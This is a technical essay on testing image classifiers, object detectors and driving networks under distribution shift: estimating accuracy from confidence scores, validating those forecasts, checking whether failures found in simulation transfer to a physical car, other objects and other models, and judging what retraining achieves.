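A model's confidence scores can also help estimate its accuracy across a whole site, without labels or a list of conditions. As *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) explains, a well-calibrated model's average confidence should match its accuracy. If such a model classifies 1,000 new images with an average confidence of 80%, about 800 of its predictions should be right.

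Most models aren't perfectly calibrated, so researchers have developed corrections. *ALSA* (2025) lists several, including the difference of confidence, which compares the model's average confidence on the new images and the test set. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 84% and an average confidence of 88% on the test set, but an average confidence of 80% at the new site. In the simplest version, the tester subtracts the eight-point drop in confidence from the test accuracy and estimates 76%. In another method, average thresholded confidence, the tester finds the confidence threshold that 84% of the test images exceed and estimates accuracy as the share of new images that exceed it.

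These methods work only if confidence falls when accuracy does. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study by Guillory and colleagues, which found that the methods become less reliable under natural changes in the data.

Accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence can be far too high when the model is tested on new varieties of familiar things. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to sort images into broad categories, such as "dog" and "fungus", and then tested them on kinds of dogs and fungi missing from the training data. For 25 categories from ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Average confidence would overestimate the accuracy by more than 20 points. The difference of confidence would give an estimate of about 80%, which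 is still 19 points too high.

Across all the datasets and networks, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 points, but confidence fell by only 2 to 16. Adjusting the confidence with labelled images of familiar varieties reduced this overconfidence but did not eliminate it. The main experiments used networks trained from scratch. Networks that had first learned from a larger set of images were less overconfident, but still overconfident.

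Su and colleagues also degraded images of familiar varieties with effects such as noise and blur until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on new varieties. On the ImageNet categories, the model's confidence fell by 18.6 points with degraded images and by 10.8 points with new varieties. A drop in confidence is therefore a better warning of a dirty lens than of an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. Even with degraded images, confidence fell much less than accuracy, which dropped by about 30 points.

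This is a potential problem for methods that learn from artificially degraded images. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, estimate an object detector's mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of how well it finds and labels objects. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then keeps only the most confident ones. The researchers calculate two scores from the boxes before and after this step:

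- **Consistency** is high if the discarded boxes lie close to a final box. For final boxes with low confidence, this tends to be a bad sign, because the detector is repeatedly picking out a place where there is no object.
- **Reliability** is high if confident final boxes overlap with many other confident boxes. This is a good sign, because the detector has repeatedly found the same object.

They then make degraded copies of several labelled datasets and fit the formula:

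estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × consistency + w₂ × reliability

To check it, they fit the three weights on all but one of the datasets and estimate the mAP on the remaining one. They report more accurate estimates than earlier methods gave. However, the weights describe how the scores and the mAP change together when image quality gets worse. If a detector reacts to unfamiliar objects the way Su and colleagues' classifiers did, its scores may stay high while its mAP falls.

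With medical images, a correction from one hospital can make matters worse at another. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, using chest X-rays from one hospital system. When they tested the networks on X-rays from another system, AUC fell by 7 to 13 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T chosen to make confidence match accuracy. Both networks were slightly underconfident at the first hospital, so T was below 1 and the scaling raised their confidence. At the second hospital, it also raised both networks' confidence in wrong answers for both diseases. For example, ResNet-50's average confidence in its wrong answers about fluid rose from 72.1% to 76.4%.

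The usual measure of calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, barely changed, so a tester who looked only at that would have missed the problem. Before scaling, the gap also ranged from about 2 to 18 points, depending on the network and the disease. Without labels from the second hospital, nobody could have known which confidence scores to trust.

Using one correction for all classes can also hide problems with rare classes, because the common classes dominate it. To avoid this, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. This tool adjusts the confidence separately for each class and combines several kinds of confidence score. They report that it estimates accuracy, F1 and AUC better than earlier methods. They designed it mainly for differences in how images are taken, such as a different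 scanner, so these results don't show that it would recognise a new variety of a disease.

### Checking a forecast before relying on it

A tester can first try the forecasting method on places that already have labels. If the test data come from five cities, the tester can leave out one city at a time, forecast the model's accuracy there from the other four, and compare the forecast with the measured accuracy. Splitting the data randomly isn't enough, because both halves then contain the same cities and cameras. When O'Brien and colleagues split BDD randomly, their average error was 0.63 points, but their errors on JAAD and Cityscapes were mostly around 10. The largest error among the omitted cities is a more realistic guide than the random-split error to how wrong the next forecast might be, though five cities are still a small sample.

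The next step is to label some images from the new site, chosen at random because picking clear or interesting ones would bias the result. The tester should write down the forecast and the lowest acceptable accuracy beforehand. Suppose the forecast is 69% and the true accuracy is 61%, as in the example with unlit streets. If the model gets 31 out of 50 images right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 74%, which includes the forecast. With 122 out of 200, it runs from 54% to 67%, which rules out 69%. A sample of 200 would reveal an error of this size about three times out of four, and a sample of 400 about 94% of the time.

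*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval.

The tester should also check each condition separately, because errors can cancel out in the overall accuracy. Suppose the model's true accuracy at the site is 76% by day and 66% at night, instead of the expected 90% and 60%. With 30% daytime images, the overall accuracy is 69%, exactly as forecast. But if the share of daytime images rises to 60% in summer, the forecast becomes 78% while the true accuracy is 72%.

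If accuracy in a condition differs from the forecast, the tester can look through the model's mistakes for a factor missing from the list of conditions, such as street lighting. They can then add it, measure accuracy again, make a new forecast and check it on a fresh random sample.

A labelled sample gives a direct estimate of accuracy at the site, but the forecast still helps the tester decide which sites are worth labelling, and it can cover seasons that the sample doesn't. For example, images from July can show whether the model's night accuracy is as expected, and reweighting can then estimate the effect of longer nights in December, but the images can't show how the model handles snow.

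After deployment, the tester can track both parts of the forecast, which are the share of each condition and the model's accuracy within it. If only the shares change, the tester can recalculate the forecast with the new ones. If the accuracy within a condition changes, the tester needs to find the cause and measure that accuracy again. Some teams already do similar monitoring. In four of the seven practitioner sessions described in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), participants reported tracking results separately for different groups in their data. Labels for new images often arrive late or not at all, so teams need to keep labelling a small random sample to detect drops in accuracy that occur without a change in the mix of conditions or the model's confidence.

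## Checking whether failures carry over to real scenes, other objects and other models

When a detector fails on a rendered car seen from a certain angle, it may or may not also fail on a photograph of a real car or on a different car, and a newer detector may handle that angle correctly. A tester needs separate evidence for each of these cases.

A recurrence rate also means little without a baseline, which here is the second model's failure rate on random pictures. Suppose the second model fails on 90% of the pictures that the first got wrong. The first model's failures are a good guide to the second's if the second fails on only 30% of random pictures, but they are no guide if it fails on 90% of those too.

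### From renderings to photographs

Hamdi and colleagues checked their results for YOLOv3 with toy vehicles, a mobile phone camera and an office lamp. They set the camera and the lamp to angles that BBGAN, their method for generating conditions that cause failures, had learned in the virtual scene. In one example, YOLOv3 gave the same wrong label to a photograph of a toy car and a rendering from the same angle. For a toy motorbike, YOLOv3 failed on 21% of the photographs taken from BBGAN's angles and 4.3% of those taken from random angles.

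The difference is in the predicted direction, but the paper doesn't give the number of photographs. One failure in 23 photographs would give 4.3%, and five in 24 would give 21%. With samples that small, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. With ten times as many photographs, it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Either way, the result covers only one toy and one camera, and a toy on a desk differs from a motorbike on a street in its surroundings and probably in how it reflects light.

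The failure rates themselves didn't carry over well. At random angles, YOLOv3 failed on between 10.4% and 53.2% of the rendered motorbike pictures, depending on the 3D model, so it failed less often on the toy than on any of the renderings. The paper also doesn't make fully clear which 3D model supplied the generated angles. For two of the three models, these angles caused failures in more than 90% of renderings, so if either was the source, most of those failures disappeared in the photographs. For the third, the rate was 16.8%, close to the toy's 21%.

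Alcorn and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and posing 3D objects to reproduce them. This shows that rendered failures can correspond to real ones, but not what share of them do. To judge how realistic their renderings were, they also made 116 pairs, each with a photograph and a matching rendering, and found that most of the renderings could pass for photographs when seen alone. A network may still react to differences that people overlook, so a tester should also run the model on both images in each pair and count how often the results agree.

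### Matched drives in a simulator and on a small car

Hamdi and colleagues tested their driving program only in simulation. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran the same driving tests in a simulator and on a physical car. The car, an open-source Donkey Car one-sixteenth of full size, drove at up to 5 km/h round an 11-metre track with no traffic. The researchers built a virtual copy of the room and track, and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real one's.

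They tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, three network designs that steer from camera images. For each design, they trained one network on 30 laps of human driving in the simulator and another on 30 laps on the real track. All six networks could drive 50 laps in their own setting without leaving the road.

The researchers then altered the camera images during the drive with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and low contrast, each at five strengths. This gave 285 tests in each setting. A test could end in a clean lap, a brief departure from the road, or a departure from which the car didn't recover. These are the numbers of clean laps:

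| Effect | Tests in each setting | Clean laps in the simulator | Clean laps on the small car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are similar, but the simulator greatly underestimated failures from changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and somewhat underestimated those from blur. It slightly overestimated failures from the other effects. Failures were also more serious on the physical car, which left the road for good in 191 tests, compared with 152 in the simulator.

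The totals could be similar even if the simulator and the real car disagreed on many individual tests. Stocco and colleagues compared individual tests using a severity score, which is zero for a clean lap and higher the earlier the car leaves the road, with a large extra penalty if it doesn't recover. The score was the same in the simulator and on the car in 58% of tests, worse in the simulator in 15% and worse on the car in 27%.

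This is a strict comparison, because two failures in different parts of the track count as a disagreement. Someone who only wants to know whether the car will stay on the road can combine the paper's other results:

| | Clean lap on the small car | Failure on the small car |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lap in the simulator | 61 | 25 |
| Failure in the simulator | about 18 | about 180 |

The bottom row is approximate because the paper's tables differ by a few tests. By this measure, the two settings agreed about 85% of the time. Both cars failed most tests, so they would have agreed almost 60% of the time even if their results had been unrelated. About 9% of the simulator's failures were false alarms, and the simulator missed about 12% of the physical car's failures.

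A clean lap in the simulator was weaker evidence than a failure, since 25 of the 86 clean laps (29%) failed when repeated on the physical car. A developer who sees no failures in a thousand simulated tests may therefore still see some on the physical car. The percentage depends on how hard the tests are, and would probably have been lower with milder effects.

Some of the disagreement may have causes other than the simulator. The two settings used separately trained networks, and two networks with the same design can fail on different images. Each test was also a single lap. If a car sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same test, two laps on the physical track could also give different results, and repeated laps would show how often this happens. The physical car had no sensor for its position on the road, so another network estimated it from the camera images. That estimate was off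 by 2.3 cm on average, on a road 52 cm wide, which could change the result when the car was near the edge.

The study also doesn't show whether simulated fog predicts the effect of real fog. Software added the fog to the camera image in both settings, so only the room, the camera and the car's mechanics were real. The researchers didn't move the camera either, the change that most impaired Hamdi and colleagues' driving program.

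Comparing only the networks' steering commands would have hidden much of the gap between the two settings. On ordinary laps, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but the physical car followed a less smooth path and corrected its course more often. Stocco and colleagues suggest this may be because real images are noisier and the car's mechanical parts respond with a delay.

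Stocco and colleagues also tested pixel attacks, in which a program adds a fixed pattern to every image to push the steering left or right. The effect was equally severe in the simulator and on the car in 20 of 36 tests, and worse in the simulator in the other 16. Under attack, Chauffeur stayed on the road in all 12 laps on the physical track but in only four of 12 in the simulator. They conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. This is reasonable if the aim is not to miss a dangerous attack, but the simulator overstated the danger in nearly half the tests.

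### Choosing which tests to repeat on the road

Physical tests are slow, so developers need to decide which simulated successes to repeat physically. Stocco and colleagues based this choice on the network's uncertainty. They ran an image through the network many times, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and measured how much the steering commands varied. For each network design, they then selected the clean simulated laps with uncertainty above the median.

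The uncertainty measure selected 42 of the 86 clean laps, and 21 of those failed on the physical car. Only four of the other 44 failed. Uncertainty was a useful guide, since a random choice of 42 laps would have found about 12 of the 25 failures. But in all four failures that it missed, the car left the road and did not return.

The paper estimates that leaving out 44 tests saves about 13 hours. At the stated average of five minutes per test, the saving is under four hours. The larger figure seems to come from treating the percentage of tests saved for each network as a number of tests.

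Stocco and colleagues also recommend using several simulators with different weaknesses, citing Borg and colleagues, who found low agreement between two simulators. Running a test in a second simulator is much cheaper than a physical drive. A failure that appears in only one simulator may come from how that simulator draws or moves things. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence, because both may leave out the same real-world detail.

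### From one object to another

The supplement to Hamdi and colleagues' paper tests whether failing angles carry over between 3D models of the same kind of vehicle. The researchers trained a generator on one model and used its angles to render another. They did this once with varying camera and lamp angles, and once with a varying camera angle and a pole in front of the vehicle. These are YOLOv3's failure rates on the second model, next to its failure rates for random conditions:

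| Generator trained on | Tested on | Camera and lamp: generated | Camera and lamp: random | Pole: generated | Pole: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | Detailed car | 0.0% | 26.0% | 36.0% | 32.4% |
| Detailed car | Simple car | 90.4% | 70.4% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Simple motorbike | Detailed motorbike 1 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 90.8% | 37.2% |
| Simple motorbike | Detailed motorbike 2 | 3.2% | 13.2% | 94.0% | 39.6% |
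| Detailed motorbike 1 | Simple motorbike | 95.2% | 53.2% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Detailed motorbike 2 | Simple motorbike | 64.8% | 53.2% | 100% | 52.0% |

Hamdi and colleagues conclude that detailed models give more transferable results than simple ones, which is well supported. They also conclude that most failures carry over to similar setups, but this doesn't hold for camera and lamp angles found on simple models. The generator's angles had a failure rate of 96.4% on the simple car, but YOLOv3 recognised the detailed car from every one of them. An engineer looking for weaknesses would have done better with random angles.

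This may be because the generator proposes only a narrow range of angles. If YOLOv3 recognises the detailed car throughout that range, the failure rate drops to zero, even though YOLOv3 fails on that car at other angles. The two cars may therefore still have some failing angles in common.

Failures with the pole carried over much better between motorbikes. This makes sense because a well-placed pole hides the same parts of a motorbike however detailed the model is. Failures found on the simple car model hardly carried over, perhaps because a pole hides a smaller share of a car.

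The table doesn't compare two detailed models, which is the comparison that would matter most in practice. A tester has to find failing conditions on the vehicles at hand and hope that they apply to others on the road. The safest approach is to search with the most realistic models available, try the resulting conditions on realistic models left out of the search, and keep the conditions that still cause more failures than random ones do.

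Alcorn and colleagues found more overlap between objects. Inception-v3 misclassified all 15 four-wheeled vehicles in 83% of the poses they sampled. It failed on about 97% of random poses for a typical object, so if failures were independent, it would misclassify all 15 vehicles in about 63% of poses (0.97^15). The 83% and 97% figures may come from different ranges of poses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that similar vehicles share failing poses. The result doesn't apply to every shape, since Inception-v3 was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from all sides.

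Alcorn and colleagues also repeated their test in bright, medium and dark lighting. For the median object, the largest difference in accuracy between two lighting levels was 2.29 percentage points. Median accuracy was only 3.09%, so lighting could have a large relative effect, but better lighting would not have solved the problem with strange poses.

### From one model to another

Hamdi and Ghanem looked for gaps in ImageNet using several networks that had all trained on it. For each class, they averaged the networks' semantic maps of ten objects. Some areas of low scores remained. They reasoned that averaging would remove the effects of each network's design and training, and leave the effect of the photographs. They therefore suggest that ImageNet has few pictures of some objects, such as cups, from the angles in these areas.

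But averaging removes only what differs between the networks. Besides their training photographs, these four shared a convolutional design, which scans a picture with small filters, and broadly similar training methods.

The rendering is another possible cause. Every network received the same images from the Neural Mesh Renderer, which Alcorn and colleagues also used and found to produce worse images than a standard renderer. If it draws a cup's handle badly from some angles, all four networks may fail at those angles, even if ImageNet contains many photographs taken from them. The object's shape can have the same effect, since a cup seen from directly above looks like little more than a circle.

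Several tests could separate these causes:

- **Training photographs:** Count how many ImageNet photographs show cups from each angle. Then add photographs from the failing angles, retrain the network and see whether the scores there improve.
- **Network design:** Map a network with a different design that has trained on the same photographs. If it recognises the cup from the failing angles, missing photographs are not a sufficient explanation.
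- **Rendering:** Render the failing angles again with a better renderer, or photograph a real cup from them.

Hamdi and Ghanem don't report any of these tests. The explanation is plausible, since Shu and colleagues' experiment with ResNet34 showed that leaving out steep views during training can cause failures at those views. But the experiment doesn't show that every shared failure has this cause.

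Alcorn and colleagues measured how often failures carry over between models. For each object, they took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a score of at least 0.9. In the median case, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%.

These rates are weaker evidence that failures carry over between models than they seem. AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same 30 objects, so knowing that Inception-v3 had failed on a pose barely helped predict whether AlexNet would. The main paper gives no such baseline for ResNet-50. YOLOv3, which was trained on a different dataset, COCO, failed on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it could be tested on. This rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often YOLOv3 fails on random poses.

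Of AlexNet's wrong labels, 10.1% matched the wrong label Inception-v3 gave, as did 27.7% of ResNet-50's. If the networks had picked among 1,000 labels evenly and independently, they would have agreed about 0.1% of the time. Some labels are much more common than others, which raises the chance of agreement, but probably not enough to explain these rates.

The shared labels are consistent with an influence from ImageNet. But something about the networks themselves must also matter, because ResNet-50 agreed with Inception-v3 much more often than AlexNet did, even though AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same photographs and given the same renderings.

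Alcorn and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared failures, and both may be true. ImageNet may lack unusual poses, and the networks may fail on even small departures from familiar poses. They report some support for the first from comparing pictures with their nearest neighbours in ImageNet. For the second, they found that changing a single angle by about 8 to 10 degrees was typically enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

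### From older models to current ones

Most of the models in these experiments appeared between 2012 and 2018, and some of their weaknesses are much smaller in newer models. The clearest improvement is in recognising objects in unusual poses, which Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well as people in Ollikka and colleagues' test. But Gemini's task was easier because it chose between two names, while Inception-v3 had to choose among 1,000.

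Sensitivity to camera position has been more persistent. Hamdi and colleagues' driving program was much more sensitive to camera position than to weather. The robot-control models UniVLA and ABot-M0 were still far more sensitive to a moved camera than to a changed background or lighting. Like the driving program, these models may have trained with too little variety in camera positions, but the similar results don't prove it.

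Current vision-language models do more than name objects, so testers look for different mistakes, such as misjudging which way a baby seat faces.

A list of an older model's failing conditions is therefore a good source of tests for a new model, but it doesn't show where the new model will fail. To find out whether a particular blind spot has shrunk, a tester should run both models on the same pictures with the same list of possible answers. Hamdi and Ghanem have published their code, as have Alcorn and colleagues, which makes this comparison easier for their experiments. The tester should also run a new search, since a newer model may fail in conditions that the old one handled well.

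### Retraining on the failures

An obvious remedy is to add pictures of the failing conditions to the training data. Hamdi and Ghanem suggest this for the angles that appear to be missing from ImageNet, but they didn't try it. Alcorn and colleagues did so with AlexNet. They added renderings of their 30 objects in misclassified poses to the ImageNet photographs, retrained the network and tested it on random poses. They also tested it on seven other 3D objects from the same classes, which they had left out of the training. These are the median results:

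| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training objects: wrong label | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| New objects: wrong label | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Training objects: wrong label with a score above 0.7 | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| New objects: wrong label with a score above 0.7 | 48.2% | 33.3% |

Retraining almost solved the problem for the 30 training objects but removed only about a tenth of the errors on the seven new objects, a limitation that testing on the training objects alone would have missed.

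The training set had only one 3D model for each class, which may explain the difference. AlexNet could learn to recognise the paintwork of one school bus from below without learning what school buses in general look like from that angle. Alcorn and colleagues think that many more 3D objects might help, but they expect models that make better use of three-dimensional information to help more.

Retraining had one clear benefit for new objects. It reduced confident errors from 48.2% to 33.3%, so a system that ignores low-scoring answers would make fewer mistakes, although it would still often fail to recognise the object.

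The results also help to explain why different networks share failures. AlexNet learned to recognise the training objects in almost any pose without a change to its design or the type of rendering, so neither can have made those poses impossible to recognise. This supports the view that the training data were part of the problem. But the poor results on new objects show that filling a gap in the data takes more than a few examples from the missing angles.

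Retraining can also help more on artificial test pictures than on natural photographs, as it did with Shetty and colleagues' segmentation network. A network retrained on renderings might similarly learn to recognise objects in the style of one renderer.

A developer who retrains a model should therefore leave out some objects and some of the failing conditions. For example, if a detector fails on cars from camera elevations above 60 degrees, the developer could retrain it on some of the cars at 60 to 75 degrees, then test it separately on the same cars at 75 to 90 degrees, new cars at 60 to 75 degrees, and new cars at 75 to 90 degrees. If only the first result improves, the detector has learned to recognise those particular cars. If only the second improves, it has learned the angles used in retraining but can't handle higher ones.

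The developer also needs to test the retrained model on real photographs taken from the failing angles, and on the original test set to check that accuracy in ordinary conditions hasn't fallen. They should then search for failures again from the beginning, because a generator trained on the old model's failures will keep proposing the conditions that retraining has just fixed. A low failure rate on those proposals is weak evidence that the model has no blind spots elsewhere.
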